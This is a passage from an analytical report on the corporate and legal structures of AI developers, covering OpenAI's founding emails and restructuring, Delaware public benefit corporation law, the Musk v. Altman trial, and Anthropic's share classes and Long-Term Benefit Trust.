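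These figures fit the idea that staff will accept lower pay to work for an organisation they believe in. They do not isolate the effect of the nonprofit form, because the recruits were also choosing famous founders, talented colleagues and an ambitious project.

Openness was another attraction, though the public and private accounts of it differed. OpenAI wrote in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever told his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, because somebody unscrupulous could misuse the research. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk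 answered "Yup".

Sutskever had a serious safety argument for secrecy, and OpenAI had promised only to strongly encourage publication. But a researcher who joined because of its openness would have wanted to know that the founders expected that openness to be temporary.

### Attracting donors

Musk suggested the $1 billion commitment that OpenAI announced in 2015. He told Brockman they needed a number much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Not For Private Gain puts OpenAI's total donations at $130.5 million, about 13% of the commitment. Musk gave less than $45 million of that, according to OpenAI's account as reported by Fortune (2024). OpenAI had said from the start that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the first few years, so the number was partly a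 message to competitors and recruits.

Musk's emails show that a donor can care about legal form. On September 20, 2017, after talks about a new for-profit had broken down, he told the other founders to do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would stop giving money until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts this worry about conversion.

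Altman replied the same day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He had a strong reason to write that because a major donor was threatening to leave, so the email is weak evidence of what he wanted. Musk's commitment to the nonprofit is also questionable, since he had spent the previous weeks negotiating for a for-profit that he would control.

### Raising capital

The need for capital is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's move to a capped-profit structure in 2019. The company gave this reason publicly at the time, and the private emails support it from at least July 2017. On July 12 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should expand its computing cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and increase its hardware spending exponentially each year. He thought it could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of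 hardware. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On July 21 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and then become a for-profit that did research and made hardware.

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he and Sutskever had approached showed some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. That December, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI chose these emails for its timeline because they helped its defence, but they were already years old, and Musk's own words support the company's explanation.

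The need for money does not explain why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge or capped returns, since both could put investors off. When somebody asked Brockman online in March 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, he answered that it needed to "custom-write rules" for a duty to the company's Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. A private message from October 2022, drafted as a reply to Musk after he complained about OpenAI's direction, gives similar reasons. The writer explained that the company had found no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". The capped-profit structure also let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it. The message is therefore some private evidence that the restrictions were an attempt to protect the mission, though it was meant to placate an angry former donor.

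The 2019 structure also let OpenAI offer employees "startup-like equity". Altman's first email to Musk in May 2015 had mentioned "startup-like compensation", so he wanted to pay researchers well from the beginning.

The founders' hopes of getting rich appear much less in OpenAI's public explanations. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of making money within a few years had been guiding their choices, and that this was why they had not pushed harder over who would control the company. They called this attitude wrong. The admission is more convincing than most of the noble motives stated in the same correspondence, because it reflected badly on them and they made it to their own partners.

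### Keeping control away from one person

A dispute over control nearly split OpenAI in 2017. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the proposed for-profit, according to a message from his associate Shivon Zilis, and insisted on being chief executive. In mid-September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to 16 members. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies to serve as the new structure.

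Sutskever and Brockman objected five days later. They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They were also wary of Altman, and wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

The two founders cared more about who would hold power than about the duties that came with it, so the PBC form did not address their objection. The form would have required directors to consider the public, but Musk would have chosen most of the directors at first.

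Musk testified at the 2026 trial that he left because his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share, while Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, the Daily Journal reported. The 2017 emails support the claim that he demanded control, at least initially, but they do not establish why he left.

In public, OpenAI expressed the fear of concentrated power more generally. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy of its 2015 announcement that Conn (2015) posted on launch day as *OpenAI Announced*. The version now on OpenAI's website ends the phrase at "as possible". It is unclear who dropped "safely" or why, but the change is a reason to check old statements against early copies.

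In private, OpenAI's founders feared what Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might do with AGI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The founders were strongly motivated to keep power from rivals and from one another, but OpenAI publicly described this motive only in general terms.

### Earning trust and presenting the structure to legislators

On January 31, 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". He also thought it should put more effort into safety and not settle for the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. He had often heard that officials mistrusted recommendations from companies, and he wanted OpenAI to give governments trusted, unbiased advice.

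Brockman seems to have believed both that OpenAI owed something to humanity and that people would trust it more for saying so. It is hard to tell from his email whether the principle or the advantage came first. He also left himself some room by committing only to try his best to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

Within weeks, OpenAI used the same language in its public Charter, writing, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promising to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and other stakeholders. Clark (2018), an OpenAI employee who later co-founded Anthropic, testified to a House of Representatives committee on April 18, 2018, eleven weeks after Brockman's email. He ended by presenting the Charter as the document that governed how OpenAI approached its mission.

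The clearest case of a developer presenting its structure to legislators is Altman's sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He told the senators that OpenAI was an unusual company because AI was an unusual technology, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). "We are governed by a nonprofit," he said, adding that the company's mission and charter committed it to maximising safety and spreading the benefits of AI broadly.

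His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) went further. In the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes, Altman wrote that the structure "ensures" that OpenAI remains focused on its long-term mission. He then listed its safeguards:

- The nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business.
- Directors owed their duty to the mission, and the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity.
- Most directors were independent and held no equity.
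- Binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees.
- The nonprofit would govern any AGI.

Most of this list describes legal arrangements that someone could check against documents. The word "ensures" is a prediction about how people would behave under them, and Altman gave the senators no evidence for it.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, challenged the prediction at the same hearing. "Missions drift," he told the senators. He read out OpenAI's original aim of working unconstrained by a need for financial return, and said that seven years later the company was largely beholden to Microsoft.

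Altman called government intervention critical and suggested that the United States consider licensing and testing the most powerful models. He did not ask for lighter regulation in return for OpenAI's structure. The hearing is therefore direct evidence that OpenAI used its form to earn legislators' trust, but not that it used the form to keep them from regulating. That trust could still have helped OpenAI, because a company that senators regard as public-spirited has a better chance of influencing the rules they write.

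### Forestalling regulation

OpenAI's private records give little support to the idea that its founders chose a nonprofit to avoid regulation. In his first email to Musk about the project, Altman wrote that they would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". A month later he was planning a public letter about regulation, to be released once the project was under way, when he expected more people to be willing to back it. Altman wanted Musk's support, which may have influenced what he wrote, but he had no obvious need to raise the subject if he hoped to keep regulators away.

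Other developers could still have had this motive. Weiss describes structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to address AI risks through self-governance rather than direct oversight by regulators. A company that appears to look after the public interest voluntarily may persuade lawmakers that they need to do less. Any developer could have adopted such a structure for this reason, but showing that a particular developer did would require evidence from that developer.

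### Anthropic's stated reasons

Anthropic has consistently said that its structure is meant to combine a public mission with commercial success. In its 2023 explanation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Weiss quotes, the company said it wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose.

Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, gave a fuller account that October. They wrote that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, while the companies developing it had "yet to be limited from the outside" by the kinds of laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. The founders wanted a legal design that would commit the company to safety and still let it earn profits for investors. They thought the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology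 and sales. The lawyers added that Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

On this account, the trust partly makes up for missing regulation. The lawyers do not argue that it should replace public rules, though a sceptic might suspect that it was also meant to make regulation look less necessary. The lawyers were describing their own client and design, so they had good reason to present both favourably, but they stated the commercial motive openly, unlike OpenAI's 2015 announcement.

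Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that the PBC form was consistent with the company's commitment to safety and responsibility, and that the trust would "help ensure" that the company balanced its goals responsibly. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its description of who holds which votes is probably reliable. A statement of motive is much harder to prove false, so the threat of a lawsuit gives less reason to trust it.

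The reasons Anthropic gives for the trust do not explain the founders' controlling share, since trustees with no financial stake could protect the mission without the founders having control. The founders may have wanted protection from impatient shareholders or from trustees who might make mistakes, or they may have wanted to stay in charge of a company that strangers could now buy into. They could have had more than one of these motives, and outsiders do not have the private correspondence that would help show which ones mattered.

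### xAI and the charge of ethics-washing

Musk's reasons for making xAI a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, a status it gave up the following year, are even less clear. The company's stated purpose, to "understand the universe", explains little about the choice of legal form. Musk had chosen a similar form in 2017 for the company through which he hoped to control OpenAI, so he evidently saw no conflict between a public-benefit label and his own power. That evidence is circumstantial, and it does not show whether he wanted to bind xAI, attract staff, distinguish it from OpenAI or improve its image.

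Critics see the public benefit corporation (PBC) label mainly as a way to look good. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025), a professor of management at Cambridge, calls the use of PBCs by AI companies "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". He argues that the companies avoid closer oversight by signalling virtue to regulators and the public, and that their stated benefits are so vague that they could justify almost anything. He cites xAI's polluting supercomputer near a predominantly Black neighbourhood in Memphis and its chatbot's praise of Hitler.

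The charge contains a claim about motives and a claim about effects. Marquis offers no private evidence that founders chose the form to mislead, and the OpenAI emails suggest that a person can be sincerely concerned and also want to look good. Even a sincerely chosen form could make regulators less vigilant, so his claim about effects does not depend on motives. To support that claim, he would need to show that officials held back because of the form, not just that a company with a benevolent label behaved badly.

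His main example also has a problem. Marquis described xAI as a PBC in July 2025, about fourteen months after it had given up its benefit status. He also treated OpenAI as one, three months before its for-profit arm became a PBC. These mistakes weaken his evidence about how PBCs behave, but the one about xAI unintentionally supports his broader case. If a professor who studies these companies still believed xAI was a PBC, then xAI had kept some of the form's reputation long after giving up its duties.

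## Statutes and court rulings: who can enforce a public purpose

A company's stated purpose restrains it only if somebody can enforce that purpose against its directors. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so Delaware's statute determines what duties their directors owe and to whom, whereas xAI's benefit status came from Nevada law. OpenAI Group is also under a nonprofit, which is subject to charity law.

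### What Delaware requires of a PBC

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the rules in eight short sections. Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Almost anything qualifies, since the definition covers any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on a category of people, communities or interests other than the shareholders.

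Section 365 requires directors to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the stated benefit. It assigns no weights, so a board could put profit first in nearly every decision and still say it had balanced all three. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last requirement is met if some sensible person might have made the same choice.

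Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director with $50 million of stock can vote to release a product early and still count as disinterested. Without a conflict, failing to balance the required interests is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's certificate says it is. Delaware companies can generally shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones, so this rule mainly protects PBC directors from having to pay damages themselves.

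Under section 366, the company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the company against them. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it, unless its certificate or bylaws require that. An AI developer could measure its progress by the number of safety papers it publishes, and report success in a year when its products did serious harm.

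### Who can sue a PBC

The public cannot enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is for humanity, but that does not entitle anyone to sue as a beneficiary.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI is still private and was valued at about $852 billion in May, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), so its shareholders would need about $17 billion worth of shares to sue. The few holders that large include the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and probably Greg Brockman, whose stake was worth about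 $30 billion according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Most of them would lose a lot if the company's value fell.

At Anthropic, which is now listed, forty people with $50,000 of shares each could meet the threshold together. Going public therefore exposes a company to more impatient investors but also gives many more people the right to sue over its mission. Delaware requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, to have held shares when the disputed decision was made, so a campaigner could not buy shares afterwards in order to sue.

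Weiss notes that nobody has reported a suit in Delaware to enforce a PBC's mission. The low odds of winning seem a likelier explanation than good behavior by boards. Weiss agrees with the Not For Private Gain campaign's second letter that the obligation is "toothless in practice". By default, even a controlling shareholder can only dismiss the directors, not overrule them.

### How a company drops the status

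It used to be harder for a Delaware company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 363 covered "certain amendments and mergers" and the votes they required. The section required a two-thirds vote in some cases, including when a company dropped its public benefit. A PBC guide listed by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) has an appendix on when that vote was required.

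Delaware's 2020 amendments removed the requirement. Section 363 now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. A PBC can drop its status through an ordinary change to its certificate, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. An existing company becomes a PBC the same way, as the online casebook H2O explains. With the board's support, holders of 60% of the votes can now abandon the public benefit, whereas before 2020 the other 40% could have stopped them.

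The old rule also made it harder for existing companies to become PBCs, so there was a case for removing it. But an easier exit makes the form a weaker signal. In the earlier numerical example, a one-in-six chance of escape was enough to make the form attractive to insincere founders. A company can still write a higher threshold into its certificate, but outsiders have to read the certificate to know whether it has.

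The 2020 amendments also gave directors more protection. Companies had previously needed to opt in to protection against claims of bad faith, but the amendments made it automatic. They also extended the minimum shareholding requirement from derivative suits to all suits over the balancing duty.

### Permission and duty

If the PBC duty is hard to enforce, it may add little to ordinary corporate law, which already lets directors spend on safety for the sake of long-term shareholder value. Weiss thinks directors can easily justify safety spending this way, because an unsafe product can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation. If a shareholder objects, the business judgment rule protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. The shareholder would have to show bad faith or a decision so wasteful that it was irrational.

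Startups have further protection, according to Weiss. They can ask investors to promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions. Delaware courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable, and never for deliberate breaches. Venture capital firms also rarely sue founders, because other founders might then refuse their money.

Allowing directors to spend money on safety is weaker than requiring them to, because they can decline, and shareholders who dislike the spending can elect someone else. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it announced its trust, writing that the main ways corporate law holds directors accountable all push them towards shareholders' financial interests.

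The permission does not cover every case. Suppose a safety delay would cost a company $200 million. Any board can approve the delay if it would save the company $250 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers. But if it would save the company only $50 million while sparing the public $1 billion of harm, the directors of an ordinary corporation would have to find some other long-term benefit to shareholders, or hope that nobody challenged them. Openly stating a public purpose can be risky. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure by the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, partly because they justified it as preserving the site's public-service culture rather than as benefiting shareholders.

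PBC directors could approve the second delay and give their real reason, but the statute would protect them equally if they rejected it. The form therefore gives directors a wider permission but does little to compel them, even though the statute calls this permission a duty. The argument that a duty is better than a permission is sound, but it applies to a duty that someone other than a large shareholder can enforce, and Delaware's PBC law does not provide one.

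### What charity law adds

A nonprofit's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose, so if its directors sell any of them, the proceeds stay with the charity. A state attorney general can sue to enforce these rules on the public's behalf without being a shareholder or donor. PBC law provides no equivalent public enforcer.

California once let only its attorney general sue to enforce a charity's purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explains how that changed in her January 15, 2026 ruling in Musk's case, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In 1964 the state's supreme court let trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity sue too, partly because it was impractical to rely on one office, but it still wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart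 and chest surgery at UCLA, which had accepted the money but failed to appoint somebody qualified.

Members of the public cannot sue a charity merely because they care about its mission. They can complain to the attorney general, who has many other duties and, in both California and Delaware, is an elected politician. But an attorney general can influence a charity without going to court. OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of both states for nearly a year before it restructured in 2025 (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

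Charity law applies most directly to a charity's own property and directors, which seriously limits it if the charity has moved its work elsewhere. According to the January order, OpenAI's nonprofit transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit arm created in 2019. After that, an attorney general supervising the nonprofit was supervising the AI laboratory's owner rather than the laboratory itself.

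### Musk v. Altman

The main court test so far is a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its donors. He sued in a California state court in early 2024, withdrew the case and filed again in federal court that August. He argued that his gifts of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular purpose. A gift to a charity can create such a trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI (2025) responded that he had no right to sue and that there was no trust to enforce.

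In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring during the case because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also indicated that if the gifts had created a trust, the balance would favour Musk, Fortune (2025) reported. In the January 2026 order, she ruled that Musk could sue as a donor even though his money had passed through intermediary funds, and that a trial would have to settle whether he had attached the conditions. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling, but donors to other nonprofits can cite it to support their own claims.

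The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation of breaching a charitable trust, them and OpenAI Group of unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted Altman off the board, the restructuring undone and, Goldman reported, $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust. The judge repeatedly kept out evidence about AI safety. She told the lawyers that a court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial", Law360 reported.

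On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports from the verdict form that after finding the first two claims barred by the time limits, the jurors skipped every remaining question, including whether anyone had breached a trust and whether Musk's own conduct counted against him. The jury was advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft.

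No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding purpose, or even whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust. The verdict was only about Musk's delay in suing.

The trust claim had a three-year time limit, so it mattered whether Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit partnership in August 2018 and that the company had announced it publicly in March 2019. Musk said he did not understand what had happened until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, agreed in January 2023. He testified that his early suspicions were like thinking someone might steal your car, which "is not the same as someone stealing it" (SFist, 2026). He also called the profit cap illusory and said OpenAI's announcements had hidden this. OpenAI testified, according to the January order, that the cap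 was "north of $250 billion" and that returns had to reach it before the nonprofit received the remainder.

Gradual change is hard for a donor to challenge. A court may see no breach at the first step, or too little harm to act on, and by the last step the deadline for suing may have passed. A nonprofit that converts in stages over several years is therefore safer from lawsuits than one that converts all at once, even if the result is the same.

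Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By May 26 his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial, on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed since. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on such questions. Murray and Andhov expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, the most likely result would be another trial.

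Law professors Murray and Andhov conclude that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk was an unusual plaintiff. He was rich enough to fund years of litigation, and he owned a competing AI company, which led the judge to call the whole trial "a gigantic irony." Most donors have neither his money nor a competitor's motive, so they would be less likely to sue.

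### A risky release

Suppose a listed PBC, whose stated public benefit is safe AI, has built a model that its safety staff think could help amateurs attack power grids. The staff ask for three more months of testing. The board reads their memo, hears that a rival will launch a similar model in two weeks, and votes to release.

| Who might object | Possible ground | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
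| Safety staff, as employees | None under PBC law | None in court, though they can protest or resign |
| A town that later loses power | None under PBC law, but possibly negligence | Depends on proving that the model caused the blackout |
| Shareholders with $2 million of stock | The directors failed to balance | Very low |
| Whoever elects the board | Needs none | High, if they want different directors |
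| Attorney general, if a nonprofit controls the company | The nonprofit's directors neglected its purpose | Uncertain |
| Donor to that nonprofit | The release broke a condition of the gift | Low, unless the condition was explicit and the donor sues quickly |

The shareholders would probably lose because the board was informed, had no conflict of interest under the statute, and had a reason that some sensible person might accept. The safety staff's memo would help the directors, since their having read it is good evidence that they knew the risks.

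The shareholders would have a better case if the chief executive had hidden the memo, or if directors had a large stake in a supplier that would profit from the launch. Directors of AI companies could realistically hold such stakes. At the OpenAI trial, Musk's lawyers pointed to Altman's stakes, worth more than $1.65 billion, in companies including the energy firm Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which have since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. No court has found that these stakes tainted a decision.

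If the board had voted for the delay and an investor had sued over the lost sales, the same protections would probably have defeated that suit too. The people who choose the directors therefore have much more influence over the release than anyone who might sue afterwards.

An attorney general would face a similar difficulty with the nonprofit. Showing that its directors had misjudged the danger would probably not be enough. The case would be stronger with evidence that they had never asked about the memo, or had let the company's investors decide for them. An attorney general could also demand documents and press for changes without suing.

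These people could ask a judge to stop the launch only if they had grounds to sue and learned of the vote in time. Boards usually meet in private, and in this example the rival's schedule leaves two weeks at most.

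## Charter documents: what binds OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of what matters in a company's charter and related agreements is who can appoint directors, remove them, veto decisions, change the rules, and see whether the company follows them. Knowing who appoints the directors is not enough to judge how binding the documents are. A trust that elects most of the board is a weak commitment if the founders can rewrite the trust, and outsiders cannot object to a breach if they have not read the rules.

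### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC that would run the whole business. The nonprofit would have given up control over how OpenAI built and released AI in return for shares. Those shares would have made it one of the world's richest charities and could have paid for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

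Investors were pressing for a new structure. SoftBank, the Japanese company that led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could reduce the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. But Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, and in April the open letter Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan.

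OpenAI abandoned that plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would control the new PBC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the change came after "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, according to the announcement reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. As an elected official, Jennings has an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also mentioned its talks with both offices when it changed course. It is harder to tell how much the open letter contributed. Its signers wrote to the attorneys general, so any influence it had probably came through them.

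OpenAI's October 27 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) describes a new public benefit corporation that the nonprofit continues to control. Delaware Attorney General Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day, more than a year after she began her review, according to her department's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring that day. The two attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it, which is different from judging that it would keep the public safe.

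### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

The OpenAI Foundation has the exclusive right to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace them at any time. This power does not depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. Neither Microsoft, whose stake is slightly larger, nor any other shareholder can elect a director.

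Microsoft has other ways to influence OpenAI. Under the terms that Fortune (2025) reported, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verify that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

OpenAI has promised stricter duties for directors than Delaware's PBC law requires. On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Suppose three more months of testing would make a dangerous model safer but lose OpenAI $200 million in sales. The directors of an ordinary PBC could delay the release or go ahead. OpenAI's directors would break their commitment if they released the model early to protect those sales. They could still argue that an early release served the mission, perhaps because a less careful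 rival would otherwise take the lead, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that their real reason was sales.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is the nearest thing to a safety veto in either company's structure. In the earlier example of a board that votes to launch a model despite its safety staff's warning, the committee could stop the launch without suing anyone or dismissing a director. But it has to learn of the danger in time and be willing to act. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the PBC's board but has the right to observe its meetings, which should help the committee learn of dangers in time.

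When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation can dismiss the PBC's directors for neglecting safety, but nearly all the people voting would have been deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The committee had the same weakness, since its three members other than Kolter sat on both boards.

OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the PBC's board. That is a modest requirement, because if the Foundation had eight directors, six could still sit on both boards and outvote the other two. The overlap helps the Foundation's directors know the business well, and they cannot complain that managers withheld information from them. But it also makes the Foundation a poor check on mistakes that the PBC's board has already made.

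Shareholders alone cannot take away the Foundation's powers, because a change to a Delaware company's charter has to start with the board, which the Foundation chooses. The Foundation's own directors are a more likely threat to those powers. They choose their successors, and in December 2024 the nonprofit's board was prepared to give up control of the business. Public officials stood in the way then, and OpenAI has promised to give them advance notice of major governance changes. Notice gives an attorney general time to object, negotiate or go to court, but does not confer a veto.

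OpenAI's June filing was confidential, so investors have no public prospectus in which to compare these commitments with its current charter.

### What OpenAI's critics won and lost

*Not For Private Gain* judged OpenAI's plan by the safeguards Sam Altman described to senators in 2023. Four of those safeguards are useful criteria.

| Safeguard in 2023 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
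| The nonprofit controls the business | Lost | Kept |
| Directors put the mission first | Replaced by a duty to balance interests | Kept for safety and security only |
| Caps limit investors' profits | Lost | Lost |
| The nonprofit governs any AGI | Lost | Weakened |

The critics also gained two things that Altman had not listed: the committee's written power to halt a release and the advance notice to the states.

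The last row depends partly on Microsoft. Its earlier licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached it. Under the October 2025 deal, an independent panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run until 2032 even if AGI arrives sooner. The Foundation still appoints the people who run the company, but it can no longer keep AGI from Microsoft by declaring that the company has built it.

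The end of the profit caps could cost the public a great deal of money. In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI put the total cap at more than $250 billion. Suppose it was exactly $250 billion. If the company eventually pays out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old rules but receives $78 billion as a 26% shareholder. If the company pays out $2 trillion, those figures are $1.75 trillion and $520 billion. The old rules are better for the nonprofit once payouts exceed about $338 billion.

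This comparison favors the caps, because each new investor would have added to the amount that OpenAI had to pay out before the nonprofit received anything, and some might have refused to invest. New share sales can also dilute the Foundation's 26%, although it has a right to additional shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Even so, the exchange left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does fairly well and probably much worse off if AI makes the company extraordinarily rich, which is the outcome OpenAI had designed the caps for.

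### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's documents divide power among more groups. Its October registration statement described five classes of stock. The company amended the statement before going public. An early amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The November 10 amendment gave a price range and share counts, which *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) used to estimate the company's value.

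| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
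| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's power and the founders' 50.1% apply to different votes, so they can't be added together. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot change the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

The structure gives the big technology companies that finance Anthropic very little formal power. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares become voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock at the time of the listing, and that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. Because Anthropic needs its equipment and credit, a supplier can have informal control without a vote, but it cannot dismiss directors.

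### The trust's majority on paper and in practice

The trust's power grew in stages, as Morley and colleagues had said it would. By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

For several months, though, the trust's appointees were not a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, works out from the company's charter and public announcements who held each seat on October 7. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi,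 whom investors had elected.

That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie as long as he had no conflict of interest. He would have decided if the board had split along those lines over a risky release. There is no evidence that the board split this way or that anyone prevented the trustees from filling the seat. They may have wanted time to find a good candidate. But the vacancy shows that the trustees can have the right to elect a majority of the board without having a majority in place.

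Anthropic says the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Lichtenberg, four of the five trustee seats had occupants in late October:

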